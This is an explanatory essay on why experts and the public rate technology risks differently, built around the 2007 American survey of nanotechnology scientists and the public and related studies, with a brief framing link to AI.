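# Why Experts and the Public Rate the Risks of New Technologies Differently: The 2007 Nanotechnology Survey and AI

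## Perceived risk, and what was expected of nanotechnology

People who work on a new technology and people who only hear about it often disagree about its dangers. Researchers have studied this disagreement since the 1970s, first over nuclear power and everyday hazards such as pesticides, and later over genetically modified food. Nanotechnology, the making and use of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, was an unusual case. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and Elizabeth Corley asked the American public and leading nanotechnology scientists the same questions. According to Nanowerk's *Some nanotechnology risks worry scientists more than the public* (2007), the public worried more about five of seven possible harms, including lost jobs, while the scientists worried more about pollution and new health problems. The possible harms of artificial intelligence also range from lost jobs to physical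 danger, so it raises the same question of whose worries to take as a guide.

### What people count when they judge a risk

Perceived risk is how risky a person judges something to be. It differs from a measured or calculated rate of harm, such as the number of deaths a year. Two people can agree on that rate and still disagree about how risky something is.

Suppose the fumes from a chemical works at the edge of a town kill, on the best estimate, one resident every ten years. The owners propose an automated plant that would cut this to one death every twenty years, but it would need 200 fewer workers and send all its fumes over a single housing estate. An engineer who counts deaths concludes that the new plant is half as risky as the old one. A woman who lives on the estate accepts both figures but calls the new plant riskier, because her neighbours never agreed to carry all of the danger,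 they have no control over how the plant runs, and her brother will lose his job. Her arithmetic is correct, so going over the figures with her again will not change her mind.

The circumstances in this case are common. *Improving Risk Communication*, a volume from the US National Academies, notes that industries that pollute air and water also provide jobs and profits, and that a measure that makes the world safer for most people can make it more dangerous for some. Strictly speaking, the woman may mean "worse" or "less fair" when she says "riskier". But a survey question about how risky something is, or how much it worries her, lets her give only one answer, which will combine the death rate with her other concerns.

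The deaths in the example belong to the health and environmental risks, which are harms to bodies or ecosystems, such as toxicity or pollution. The brother's job belongs to the social risks, which are harms that come through institutions and livelihoods, such as lost jobs, lost privacy or an arms race. The two categories overlap somewhat, since unemployment can make people ill, but the distinction affects who can study which risks. A toxicologist can expose lung cells to a new particle and see what happens, but can't test in a laboratory whether the particle will lead a factory to close. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, suggests that this is why natural scientists who think about the risks of nanotechnology concentrate on the ones that natural science can investigate.

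Comparing expert and public judgments fairly requires a paired survey, meaning two surveys that ask both groups the same or nearly the same questions. Otherwise, a difference in wording can be mistaken for a difference in opinion. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, cites a much-discussed comparison from the United States. In a 1987 Environmental Protection Agency study, experts placed indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In Roper opinion polls from about the same time, the public put chemical waste disposal and water pollution first and indoor air pollution much lower. The gap is probably real, with experts more worried than the public about indoor air pollution. But the agency's experts and Roper's respondents took part in separate exercises, so some of the difference may come from what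 each group was asked to judge.

Even when the questions are paired, the results can depend on who counts as an expert. In practice, an expert is anyone a study treats as knowledgeable, usually because of their publications or job. Nanoscientists, for instance, are scientists or engineers who publish on nanotechnology. They may know exactly how to grow carbon nanotubes (hollow threads of carbon) but know little about what the tubes do in a lung and have no special knowledge of the labour market. They also earn a living from the field. A study that recruited toxicologists or labour economists instead might well find different worries. The statement that "experts see less risk" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the study chose its experts.

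### Nuclear power, modified food and the deficit model

By 2007 researchers had come to expect scientists to see less risk in a technology than the public did. Nuclear power was the clearest case. In *Rating the Risks*, an early study of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest. A third lay group, members of the Active Club, ranked it eighth. Experts judged it much less risky than the lay groups did.

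Much of that gap came from the thought of a catastrophe. When respondents estimated deaths for a disastrous year, almost 40 percent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 deaths or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, even with the most unfavourable weather and population density. It put the odds against such an accident at about two million to one in a year with 100 reactors running. Prompt deaths exclude people who would die of cancer years later, and respondents had no reason to exclude them, so the two sets of figures are not quite comparable, but the difference between them is still very large.

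Genetically modified food was the more recent case, and the more alarming for anyone promoting a new technology. Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2005) write in *Imagining nanotechnology* that many Americans were relaxed about modified crops, while public opinion in Europe held back their development and use. Public doubt there had commercial and political consequences.

Many scientists and officials explained the pattern by assuming that the public disagrees with scientists because it lacks knowledge. Their critics called this assumption the deficit model. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research* (PUS stands for public understanding of science), trace the idea through two periods. From the 1960s, the worry was that people did not know enough facts, and survey researchers tested them with quiz items such as whether the sun goes round the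 earth. After 1985, the worry was that people were not positive enough about science, and Bauer and colleagues sum up the working rule of this period as "the more you know, the more you love it". Applied to risk, the model held that lack of knowledge produces negative attitudes and biased perceptions of risk, and that experts avoid this bias because they have the knowledge. On this view, the gap between the two groups reflects the public's ignorance, and educating the public should bring its views into line with those of the experts.

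At least some people who wrote about risk did hold this view, although the name "deficit model" came from an opponent. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traces the name to a draft paper that Brian Wynne, a scholar of science and society, wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. Critics usually cited the Royal Society's 1985 Bodmer report as the model's source, but Nerlich reread the report and found little sign of the model. The report did call for the public to understand more science and expected this to lead to better decisions, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". One passage about "deficiencies in knowledge" comes closer to the model. J. H. Fremlin's 1985 book on the risks of power production, which Wynne and a co-author quoted, fits it better. Fremlin blamed public worry about energy supplies on "ignorance fed with well-meant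 misinformation by ill-informed media".

By 2007 the deficit model had a poor record as an explanation. Bauer and colleagues report that people who know more science tend to view it a little more favourably, but that on controversial subjects the correlation shrinks or vanishes, and that well-informed people differ among themselves more than others do. Knowledge seems to make attitudes firmer, whether favourable or not. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested the deficit model together with its rivals on survey data and concluded that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes. But the model did worst on disputed technologies, where people most wanted to use it. It also cannot explain someone like the woman on the estate, who has all the facts and weighs them differently.

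Wynne thought the assumption also did harm. Scientists who regard the public as ignorant do not trust it, and the public distrusts them in return. Surveys then pick up negative attitudes, which the scientists take as proof that they were right. Simis (2016) suggests that the assumption persists partly because many science degrees lack formal training in public communication, and reports that scientists with a less positive view of the social sciences are more likely to hold it.

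### Nanotechnology becomes a public issue

Manufacturers were selling carbon black, a nanoparticle used as a pigment and in tyre rubber, before 1903, but the ambitions and funding for nanotechnology grew around 2000. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, began in 2001, and Mody quotes its promoters on a "next industrial revolution" comparable to running water, electricity and antibiotics. In 2004 the firm Lux Research forecast government investment of $4.6 billion, about a third each from North America, Asia and Europe, and the US National Science Foundation predicted that the technology would be worth trillions of dollars within a decade. Such large promises raised questions about what else might change. Nanoscientists often answered that their field was not new enough to need special scrutiny, which was hard to reconcile with the talk of a revolution.

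The most vivid fear was "grey goo", what would remain if molecule-sized machines never stopped copying themselves and consumed everything around them. K. Eric Drexler, a futurist whose books popularised the field, had described such self-copying machines. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, warned of runaway self-replication in *Wired* magazine in 2000, and Michael Crichton based his 2002 novel *Prey* on a similar idea. Opponents also worried about invisible surveillance devices, miniature weapons and the unknown effects of nanotubes. In 2002 campaigners tried to persuade heads of state at the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development to back a moratorium on nanomaterials. Gaskell and colleagues compare this with the early days of biotechnology in the 1970s, when biologists themselves called for a pause and halted some of their experiments until the risks were clearer.

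Much of this may not have reached the public. Gaskell and colleagues counted 110 articles on nanotechnology in the *New York Times* and 66 in the London *Independent* from 1990 to 2003. Coverage of risks grew between 2002 and 2003, but three sources dominated it: Crichton's novel, a report by the campaigning organisation ETC Group, and a speech by Prince Charles.

In 2003 Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned an independent study of nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. A member of its working group complained in Physics World that hardly a week passed without a new scare story or the announcement of a breakthrough. The academies published their findings in July 2004. According to the summary on the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) page, they saw many benefits and called for public debate. They also saw an "immediate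 need" for research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, which they described as one small area of the field, and recommended regulation to control exposure. The academies had thus said publicly, three years before the American surveys, that nobody yet knew how safe these particles were.

American officials had the dispute over genetically modified food in mind. Mody writes that when Congress required research on the social side of nanotechnology in a 2003 act, it did so largely to help scientists answer Joy and Crichton. The Human Genome Project had set a precedent with its programme of ethical and social research, which had a reputation for heading off public fears about eugenics. The policymakers' plan followed the deficit model. In Mody's account, they assumed that nanotechnology would follow the course of biotechnology, that fear of toxic effects would set off the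 opposition, and that the remedy was to teach people about the benefits and the lack of harm.

Mody argues that the plan rested on a misreading of the food dispute. Historians and sociologists who studied the dispute traced it mostly to anxiety about globalisation, unaccountable companies, and distrust of institutions built up through episodes such as the mad cow disease scare of 1996 and the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. (Gaskell and colleagues date the worst of the conflict to the middle and late 1990s, so the epidemic can only have deepened existing distrust.) Toxicity was also a concern, largely as a matter of fairness, because large corporations stood to gain while consumers and the environment would bear any risk. If Mody is right, studies showing that modified food was harmless would have answered only part of the complaint.

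The federal budget still favored toxicology. For 2009, the Initiative planned to spend $76.4 million on environmental, health and safety research, compared with $40.7 million on education, outreach and all other social questions combined. It had claimed $68 million of safety research for 2006, but according to an inventory at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, that figure was $55 million too high and also left out $8 million of other safety work.

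The feared public revolt against nanotechnology did not come. Making Science Public's 2018 *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* says that the excitement faded and the public never paid the subject much attention. Nobody could know that in early 2007, and an official who trusted the lesson of genetically modified food would have expected any survey to find the public afraid of nanoparticles and scientists calm about them.

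## The 2007 survey of nanotechnology scientists and the American public

Between May and July 2007, the University of Wisconsin Survey Center asked two groups of Americans, ordinary adults and the most cited authors in nanotechnology, about the same list of the technology's possible harms and benefits. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) reported the results in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, a commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*. The scientists were less worried than the public about five of the seven harms and more worried about the other two, pollution and health.

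### Who answered, and how the team found them

For the public survey, interviewers spoke by telephone with 1,015 adults across the United States. The response rate was 30.6 percent, even though the interviewers called back and tried to persuade people who had refused. The authors reported a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 percentage points.

To find the scientists, the team started from more than 90,000 nanotechnology publications that appeared in a large citation database between January 2005 and July 2006. They kept first authors and contact authors who worked in the United States and whose nanotechnology papers had at least five citations. They dropped the few graduate students, many of whom had moved and were hard to trace. That left about 1,000 people, who were sent a questionnaire in up to three mailings. Of these, 363 replied, a response rate of 39.5 percent. The survey's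 margin of error was about 5 percentage points.

An expert in this study is therefore someone whose research on nanotechnology other researchers cite. The citation rule kept out people from unrelated fields who had published a single paper on the subject. It also determined the group's mix of expertise. Of those who replied, 38 percent were chemists, 22 percent physicists, 17 percent engineers, 10 percent materials scientists and 6 percent biologists. Only 6 percent worked in industry, and 80 percent held a government grant.

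Technology Law Source, a law blog, gave much smaller numbers, writing that about 304 members of the public and 143 nanoscientists responded. The writer seems to have multiplied the numbers of completed interviews, 1,015 and 363, by the response rates, but those numbers already include only the people who answered.

Both groups answered identically worded questions, the public by telephone and the scientists on paper. People on the telephone have to answer a stranger at once and may agree with a statement just to be obliging, while a scientist with a printed form can stop and think. If the telephone made people more likely to agree, it raised the public's figures on every item. Part of the public's lead on five of the harms would then come from the survey method, and the scientists' lead on health and pollution would be larger than it looks. The data cannot show whether this happened, because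 neither group answered by both methods.

### What the two groups answered

The published chart shows the percentage of each group who agreed that nanotechnology may lead to a particular outcome. Its bars are not labeled with numbers, and the text of the commentary gives no figures for individual harms. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's press release, *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists*, gives figures for pollution and health. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's summary, *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), gives rough figures for robots.

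| Possible harm | More concerned group | Public | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Public | no figure | no figure |
| Use of the technology by terrorists | Public | no figure | no figure |
| An arms race | Public | no figure | no figure |
| Loss of jobs | Public | no figure | no figure |
| Self-replicating robots | Public | about 10% | about 5% |
| More pollution | Scientists | 15% | 20% |
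| New health problems | Scientists | 20% | over 30% |

Readers have to measure the bars against the axis to get a percentage for lost jobs, but the order of the bars sets some limits. According to Technology Law Source, privacy came first for the public, health fifth, pollution sixth and robots last. Lost jobs must therefore have come second, third or fourth, at 20 percent or more. The axis stops at 50 percent, so no more than half of the public can have agreed that jobs would be lost. Among the scientists, health came first, pollution fourth and robots last. By average score, the scientists ranked health, privacy, terrorism and environmental harm above the rest, which leaves lost jobs fifth or sixth. The share of scientists who agreed about jobs was probably between the 5 percent for robots and the 20 percent for pollution.

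A 2004 telephone survey gives a better idea of how strongly the public felt. *Measuring risk/benefit perceptions of emerging technologies* (Binder, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2011) quotes its statement about employment: "Because of nanotechnology we may lose more U.S. jobs." On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree), the average answer was 4.89, slightly on the disagreeing side of the 5.5 midpoint. The averages for statements about other risks were 4.99 for an arms race, 3.29 for self-replicating robots and 6.43 for loss of privacy. Answers on jobs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.95, so some people must have agreed firmly while others dismissed the idea. If opinion had not moved much by 2007, the people who worried about jobs were a minority of the public, though a larger one than among the scientists.

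The seven benefits were:

- better treatment of diseases
- a cleaner environment
- a solution for energy problems
- a revolution in the computer industry
- improved national security
- an improvement in human abilities
- an economic boom

The scientists were more hopeful than the public about all of these, and NNI reports that the largest gaps were on disease, the environment and energy. The scientists ranked the treatment of disease first, while the public ranked the computer industry first. The scientists were more likely than the public to expect nanotechnology to help clean up the environment, but also more likely to expect it to add to pollution.

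Overall, the results fit the old pattern. Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2011), in *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology*, found that the public saw greater risks and smaller benefits than experts did, and gave less support to federal funding. A survey with only a general question about whether nanotechnology was risky would not have revealed the reversal on health and pollution.

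### How much of the gap could be chance

The two published pairs of percentages allow a rough check. The standard error of a difference is the typical amount by which it would vary if the team repeated both surveys with new samples of the same size. For health, take 30 percent of 363 scientists and 20 percent of 1,015 members of the public:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 363 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,015) ≈ 0.027

The standard error for the health gap is 2.7 percentage points, so the gap of 10 points is about 3.7 standard errors. If the two groups held the same view, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tries. For pollution, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the gap of 5 points is about 2.1 standard errors and would occur by chance about once in 28 tries. Researchers conventionally require a probability of one in 20 or less, which the health gap meets easily and the pollution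 gap only narrowly.

Rounding could change whether the gap on pollution is statistically significant. Shares of 19.5 and 15.4 percent would also round to 20 and 15, but the gap between them is only 1.7 standard errors. The researchers had the exact answers, and they describe the scientists as significantly more concerned. The formula also treats the scientists as a small sample from a huge population, when more than a third of everyone on the list replied. Adjusting for that raises the gap between 20 and 15 percent to about 2.5 standard errors. However, the researchers compared the groups on 14 items, so one borderline result would not be very surprising. The gap on pollution equals about 18 of the 363 scientists.

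The scientists who did not return the form are a bigger concern. If 12 percent of them would have agreed about pollution, compared with 20 percent of those who replied, the figure for all the scientists would be 15 percent, the same as the public's. The gap on health would close if about 13 percent of the missing scientists agreed, compared with 30 percent of those who replied. There is no particular reason to think that the missing scientists were so much less worried. But people who worry about a subject may be more willing to fill in a form about it, and the margin of error does not include that effect. The public survey has the same weakness and an even lower response rate.

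The health result is therefore fairly solid, and the pollution result is suggestive. For lost jobs, the calculation requires reading the percentages off the chart, so the size of that gap should carry little weight. Its direction is more certain because the authors state it explicitly.

### Why scientists might worry more about health

Scheufele and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the fact that safety had been discussed largely among scientists and officials. These groups had been arguing for some time about how little systematic research there was on the risks of nanomaterials. The argument began with particular toxicological questions and then widened. In 2006 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering repeated their call for safety research and asked for common standards for it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection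 Agency held public hearings. A chemist who published on nanotechnology would almost certainly have known about this debate, but most other people could have missed it.

Campaigners also took their case to officials more than to the public. In November 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wrote to the Environmental Protection Agency asking it to regulate products with silver nanoparticles under federal pesticide law. Amazon and the retailer Sharper Image then removed references to nanotechnology from their descriptions of such products, including food containers sold as "Fresher Longer". If anything, this left shoppers with fewer signs that they were buying nanotechnology. The authors say that the public hardly noticed the campaign.

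The press did little to spread the discussion. According to Technology Law Source, Scheufele had earlier counted just over 1,200 articles on nanotechnology in major newspapers in 2004 and about the same number in 2005. Only about a fifth dealt with health, safety, the environment or regulation. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) reviewed studies of media content and found that coverage was rare and mostly concentrated on technological progress. In annual polls for the Woodrow Wilson Center, 42 percent of Americans said in both 2006 and 2007 that they had heard nothing about nanotechnology.

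The scientists' concern was largely about missing evidence. "Scientists aren't saying there are problems," Scheufele said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison release. He said they did not know whether there were, because nobody had done the research. David Guston, a co-author, made the same point in Arizona State University's *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists*. Scientists therefore had a reason for concern that most of the public, unaware of this gap in research, did not have.

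This explanation is plausible, but the surveys did not test it. Evidence for it would be, for instance, a finding that scientists who followed the safety debate closely worried more than colleagues who did not. Ho and colleagues found that experts relied on their trust in scientists when they judged the risks of nanotechnology, which fits the explanation loosely. Physicists and chemists may well have taken their views on toxicity from the few colleagues who studied it, since hardly any could have tested a particle on living tissue themselves.

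The authors give no particular reason for the public's greater worry about jobs. One possibility is that Americans in 2007 were already familiar with worries about lost jobs, lost privacy, terrorism and an arms race, and could attach them to almost any new technology without knowing how it worked. People need more specific information to suspect that a very small particle might behave differently in the body from a larger piece of the same material. Binder and colleagues note that people who are new to a subject answer survey questions with whatever comes to mind first. The wording of some questions may also have brought these familiar worries to mind. The statement about privacy, for example, mentioned "tiny new surveillance devices", which are easy to picture.

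Low awareness also makes the public's figures hard to interpret. The Environmental Protection Agency's newsletter, *Public Involvement Network News*, reported a 2007 poll in which 51 percent of the public would not judge nanotechnology's risks and benefits. Another quarter expected the two to be about equal, 18 percent thought the benefits would be greater, and 6 percent thought the risks would be. The chart in the commentary shows agreement as a percentage of respondents. If those respondents included people with no opinion, the chart does not separate them from people who disagreed. If a third of the public had no view on health, for example, the 20 percent who agreed would be 30 percent of those who had one, and most of the gap with the scientists would be gone. The public's lead on jobs would grow.

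### Whom the public trusted

The scientists were well placed to tell the public about their concerns. Scheufele and colleagues found that the public trusted university and industry scientists for information about nanotechnology much more than government bodies, regulatory agencies or the news media. They describe these scientists as among the few most trusted groups, while the University of Wisconsin–Madison release ranks scientists first. Neither the paper nor the release gives percentages.

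The researchers saw an unusual opportunity in this. Scientists generally hope to calm the public about a new technology, but here they might have to explain why people should be more concerned about some of the risks. Scheufele doubted that scientists were ready and complained that they treat communication as an afterthought. His colleague Elizabeth Corley warned that the gap could eventually weaken public support for funding some areas of nanotechnology.

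"Scientists worry about some risks more than the public" called the gap a sign of "serious communication deficits". As part of the remedy, it endorsed an earlier call to "educate the public aggressively with facts" about risks and benefits. This resembles the deficit model, but that model expects knowledge to reduce worry, and the scientists' answers on health suggest that people who learned more about nanotechnology might worry more. The paper also said plainly that it was not claiming that the scientists were right and the public wrong, or that the public ought to be more alarmed.

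Facts alone might not have changed public opinion much in either direction. *Making sense of policy choices*, an analysis of what appears to be the same telephone survey, found no significant link between factual scientific knowledge and support for federal funding of nanotechnology. It did find links between that support and trust in scientists, religious belief and deference to scientific authority. People seem to have relied on sources and values they already had. Their trust in scientists had not yet been tested much, because there had been no public dispute over nanotechnology in which scientists had to take sides. This trust also concerned what scientists could tell people about nanotechnology, so it is not evidence that the public would have believed their predictions about employment.

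### What agreement with "may" means

Both groups said whether they agreed that certain harms may happen. They were not asked how likely each harm was or how bad it would be. One scientist might think that nanoparticles have a one in a hundred chance of causing a rare lung disease, while another might expect them to cause thousands of deaths. Both could agree that nanotechnology may lead to new health problems, and the chart would count their answers equally.

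Most respondents presumably read "may" as something like "is likely enough to matter", and each had to decide how likely that was. They cannot have taken the word quite literally, because any careful scientist should accept that a new class of materials might cause some new health problem, and only a little over 30 percent of the scientists agreed. If scientists set the bar higher than other people, perhaps because they are used to demanding evidence, they would agree less often even when they thought a harm just as probable. Some of the gap on jobs could have come from this. On health, where scientists agreed more often than the public, a higher bar would mean that the survey understated the difference in concern.

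The statement about jobs is vaguer than the others. A respondent who agreed that the country may lose more jobs might have been thinking of machines that replace factory workers, foreign companies that master the technology first, or an old industry that disappears when a new material replaces its product. It is also unclear whether new jobs elsewhere should offset the lost ones, so an economist who expected nanotechnology to open more factories than it closed could reasonably agree or disagree.

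### Expertise in nanotechnology and expertise in jobs

Suppose a chemist invents a coating that makes tyres last twice as long. She knows better than anyone how fast the rubber wears and what the coating costs to make in a laboratory. But whether tyre workers lose their jobs depends on how much tyre companies charge for the new product, whether drivers respond by driving more, whether exports grow, and whether the workers can find other jobs nearby. Even labour economists, who study such questions, find them hard. If a survey asks the chemist about jobs, she answers from general knowledge, as would most other people who read the news.

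Her expertise does help with part of the problem. If she knows that the coating will never survive a hot road, she can say with some authority that it will not close any factories. Scientists who thought many of the promised applications were decades away may have discounted job losses for that reason, and they may have been right. But the same scientists were more likely than the public to expect an economic boom, so doubt about whether nanotechnology would have large effects does not explain their answers very well.

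Few of the 363 scientists surveyed were specialists in toxicity, which weakens their authority on health. But they had read the literature on the materials and handled them at work. They also had some reason to play down the dangers of a field that paid their salaries, which makes their readiness to admit a health risk more credible. The same interest would push them to play down job losses, and they had no special knowledge of that subject to counter that bias.

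Arizona State University's *Scientists, public differ on nanotechnology regulation views* describes a 2009 study of the same questionnaires, which found that economically liberal scientists were more willing to support regulation than economically conservative ones. Scheufele attributed this to the lack of conclusive data about the risks. He said policymakers who ask scientists about inconclusive findings will get "both their professional judgment and their personal views". Personal views probably played a larger part in the scientists' answers about employment than in those about toxicity, because employment has less to do with chemistry.

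The scientists were less concerned than the public about lost jobs, but later retellings of the study sometimes wrongly describe them as unconcerned. The University of Wisconsin–Madison release says only that lost jobs and lost privacy were "less of a concern for scientists" than for the public. Fewer scientists than members of the public worried about privacy, for example, but it was still among the scientists' highest-ranked risks, and they named surveillance and privacy as one of the areas that most urgently needed new regulation. They ranked job losses lower. The exact share who worried about jobs is uncertain, but it was above the roughly 5 percent who worried about self-replicating robots.

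The authors took their title from the reversal on health and pollution, which worried scientists more than the public, rather than from the gap on jobs. They introduced the scientists' lower concern about most risks with the words "not surprisingly". A Swiss comparison earlier in 2007, which they cite as exploratory, had pointed to the usual pattern of calmer experts, and the American data were far larger. Jobs was one of five risks that worried the scientists less than the public, and the surveys contain no evidence about which group's expectations of employment were better.

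## Other surveys and interviews on nanotechnology

Shortly before the American surveys, a Swiss study, *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards* (Siegrist, Keller and colleagues, 2007), asked 375 lay people and 46 experts about 20 uses of nanotechnology. Respondents read a short description of each use and rated its risks and benefits on a five-point scale. The experts rated the risks much lower overall and in every category of use, according to Nanowerk's *Trust will be a key factor in the public's acceptance of nanotechnology* (2007).

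Lay people rated asbestos, mobile phones and genetically modified tomatoes, which the researchers had added to the list, as riskier than every use of nanotechnology. Of the nanotechnology uses, sunscreen, ammunition, food packaging and the release of medicines worried them most. The experts also rated asbestos the riskiest. They trusted government agencies more than lay people did to protect people's health from nanotechnology, and Besley notes that trust was the only factor that influenced their risk judgments. For lay people, expected benefits and general views of technology mattered as well.

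Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues (2007), who include some of the same researchers, reported in *Risks and nanotechnology* that the public was "more concerned than experts and industry". The Swiss team's evidence on industry came from a questionnaire about what companies did. Of the companies that made or used nanomaterials, 65 percent said they did no risk assessments of them. This suggests neglect, but the companies may still have been concerned about the risks. Harthorn (2018), in *Engineered nanomaterials in societal context*, describes a 2010 survey of 78 companies in 14 countries about six types of nanomaterial. The share of answers that were either "don't know" or a moderate to high risk ran from 64 percent for metal oxides to 83 percent for quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals). Industry leaders also strongly opposed regulation, so a company can evidently worry about a material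 and still resist rules for it.

### Why the Swiss and American results differ

The Swiss respondents rated the risk of each product as a whole, whereas the Americans answered separately about each kind of harm. This difference alone could make experts seem more worried than the public about some harms in one survey and less worried overall in the other. Suppose a chemist's worry about nanotechnology, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 4 for health, 1 for privacy and 1 for jobs, while a shop assistant's is 3 for each. The chemist worries more about health, but if both give a single score by averaging the three, the chemist answers 2 and the shop assistant 3. The same two people would fit the American pattern when asked about each harm and the Swiss pattern when asked for one overall score.

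This explanation can't account for the whole difference between lay people's and experts' ratings. Hardly anyone fears losing their job or privacy because of a sunscreen. Risk ratings for sunscreen and food packaging must be mostly about health, yet the Swiss lay people still gave both higher ratings than the experts did.

The descriptions are a likelier one. An American who had never heard of nanotechnology had only the interviewer's words to go on, while a Swiss respondent had just read about its use in something people put on their skin. A poll from the same summer gives an idea of how much a short description can do. For Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007), interviewers questioned 1,014 American adults on 27 and 28 August 2007. Besides the 42 percent who had heard nothing about nanotechnology, 29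 percent had heard just a little, 21 percent some and only 6 percent a lot. (Besley's review gives the share who had heard "a lot" in these annual polls as 24 to 31 percent, but that range fits "a lot" and "some" added together.)

The interviewers asked whether the risks or the benefits of nanotechnology would be greater. They then read out a few paragraphs on both and asked again. The paragraphs mentioned benefits such as new medical treatments and cheaper energy, and risks such as invisible monitoring devices and harm from breathing in nanomaterials.

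| Group | Risks will outweigh benefits, before the briefing | After the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 6% | 22% |
| Men | 5% | 15% |
| Women | 7% | 29% |
| Had heard a lot | 8% | 8% |
| Had heard some | 7% | 11% |
| Had heard just a little | 8% | 20% |
| Had heard nothing | 4% | 31% |

The share who expected the benefits to be greater also rose, from 18 to 30 percent, but worry grew more, and nearly all of that increase came from people who had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Hart had found a similar, smaller shift in 2006. Neither poll had a comparison group that answered twice without the briefing, so some people may have picked a side only because the interviewer asked again. Still, if the Swiss descriptions worked the same way, they would have raised lay people's ratings but barely changed those of experts, who already knew most of the information.

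The answer choices in a survey can affect its results as much as the information given to respondents. Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009), in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology*, report that 77 percent of 1,000 Germans felt good or very good about nanotechnology in the autumn of 2007, but the questionnaire had no neutral answer. An American survey in December 2006 asked the same question with a neutral answer, and 78 percent chose it. Germans may have been more positive than Americans, but the missing option must explain much of such a large gap.

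The expert sample is the weakest part of the Swiss study, because it had only 46 people, all from a single European conference. A percentage from a random sample of 46 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with 5 for the American scientists, and people at one conference might also differ from the rest of their field. The same 46 people gave the low ratings for all 20 uses, and Siegrist told Nanowerk that some people rate every use of nanotechnology favourably while others rate every use badly, so the ratings are not 20 separate confirmations.

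The three extra hazards may also have affected the ratings. Anyone who took asbestos as the top of the scale would have rated sunscreen lower because of it. Experts probably knew more about the harm asbestos had done, so it may have lowered their ratings more than the public's, but this is a guess.

An Australian study, *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, had a similar result to the Swiss comparison and included many more experts. It found that 66 percent of the public saw nanotechnology as a risk to health, compared with 27 percent of academics. For nanotechnology in food, the figures were 85 and 55 percent. Officials and business people were mostly less worried than academics, with 21 and 5 percent respectively seeing a risk to health, but each group had only about 20 people. In both Switzerland and Australia, the public worried more than the experts about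 products whose main danger would be to health. Only the American surveys found that scientists worry more than the public about health.

Some later papers overstate that finding. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* cites early work as showing that experts were more worried "overall" than the public about engineered nanomaterials. If that work includes the 2007 surveys, the description of them is wrong, because the scientists were less worried than the public about five of the seven harms.

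### How nanoscientists group the risks

The findings about American scientists' own priorities have better support. Besley and two colleagues surveyed 177 American nanotechnology researchers and published the results in 2008. These researchers also saw the greatest risks in public health and the environment, and they thought those areas most needed regulation and had the least adequate existing rules. The two surveys are not fully independent, since both teams found their scientists through the same database of journal articles, and some people may have answered both.

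Besley's team also used factor analysis, a method that looks for questions whose answers rise and fall together. Suppose that researchers who give toxicity a high score nearly always give pollution a high score as well, but that their score for toxicity is no guide to their score for privacy. The analysis then treats toxicity and pollution as two signs of one underlying concern, called a factor, and privacy as a sign of another. With two factors, it describes each answer as a weighted sum:

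answer = a × (first factor) + b × (second factor) + remainder

A computer calculates the weights a and b for each question so that the sums reproduce the correlations among all the answers as closely as possible. For toxicity, a would be large and b close to zero, and for privacy the reverse. The calculation doesn't give the factors a meaning, so the researchers name each one based on the questions that have large weights on it.

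The questions in this survey fell into two groups. One covered health and the environment. The other, which the team called "social risks", covered invasion of privacy, weapons and economic effects. A scientist's worry about toxicity therefore did not predict his worry about the economy well. This fits the 2007 results, in which scientists worried more than the public about one kind of risk and less about the other. The analysis does not show which kind worried scientists more. It also can't show that scientists separate the two more sharply than other people do, because the survey did not include the public.

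### Which nanoscientists wanted regulation

Corley and Scheufele, with a third researcher, went back to the 2007 questionnaires to see which of the 363 scientists wanted regulation. The main findings in *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* are that support for regulation rose with perceived risk and that women were more supportive than men. Materials scientists also supported regulation more than scientists in other fields did. A scientist's general view of the benefits made no significant difference.

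Support for new rules also depended on the use. Besides surveillance and privacy, the scientists saw the greatest need for new rules in human enhancement, medicine and the environment. They were most likely to consider existing rules sufficient for military uses and for machines and computers. Most of the scientists worked in academic research, and they were slightly more willing to regulate commercial research than academic research.

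Scientists who worried more about a specific harm on the questionnaire tended to support regulation more, except when the harm was the loss of American jobs. This may be because the questions were about regulating research. Rules on how a laboratory handles nanoparticles would do little for a worker whose factory closes, so scientists who worried about jobs had no special reason to want such rules. Low support for regulation is therefore not evidence of low concern about employment.

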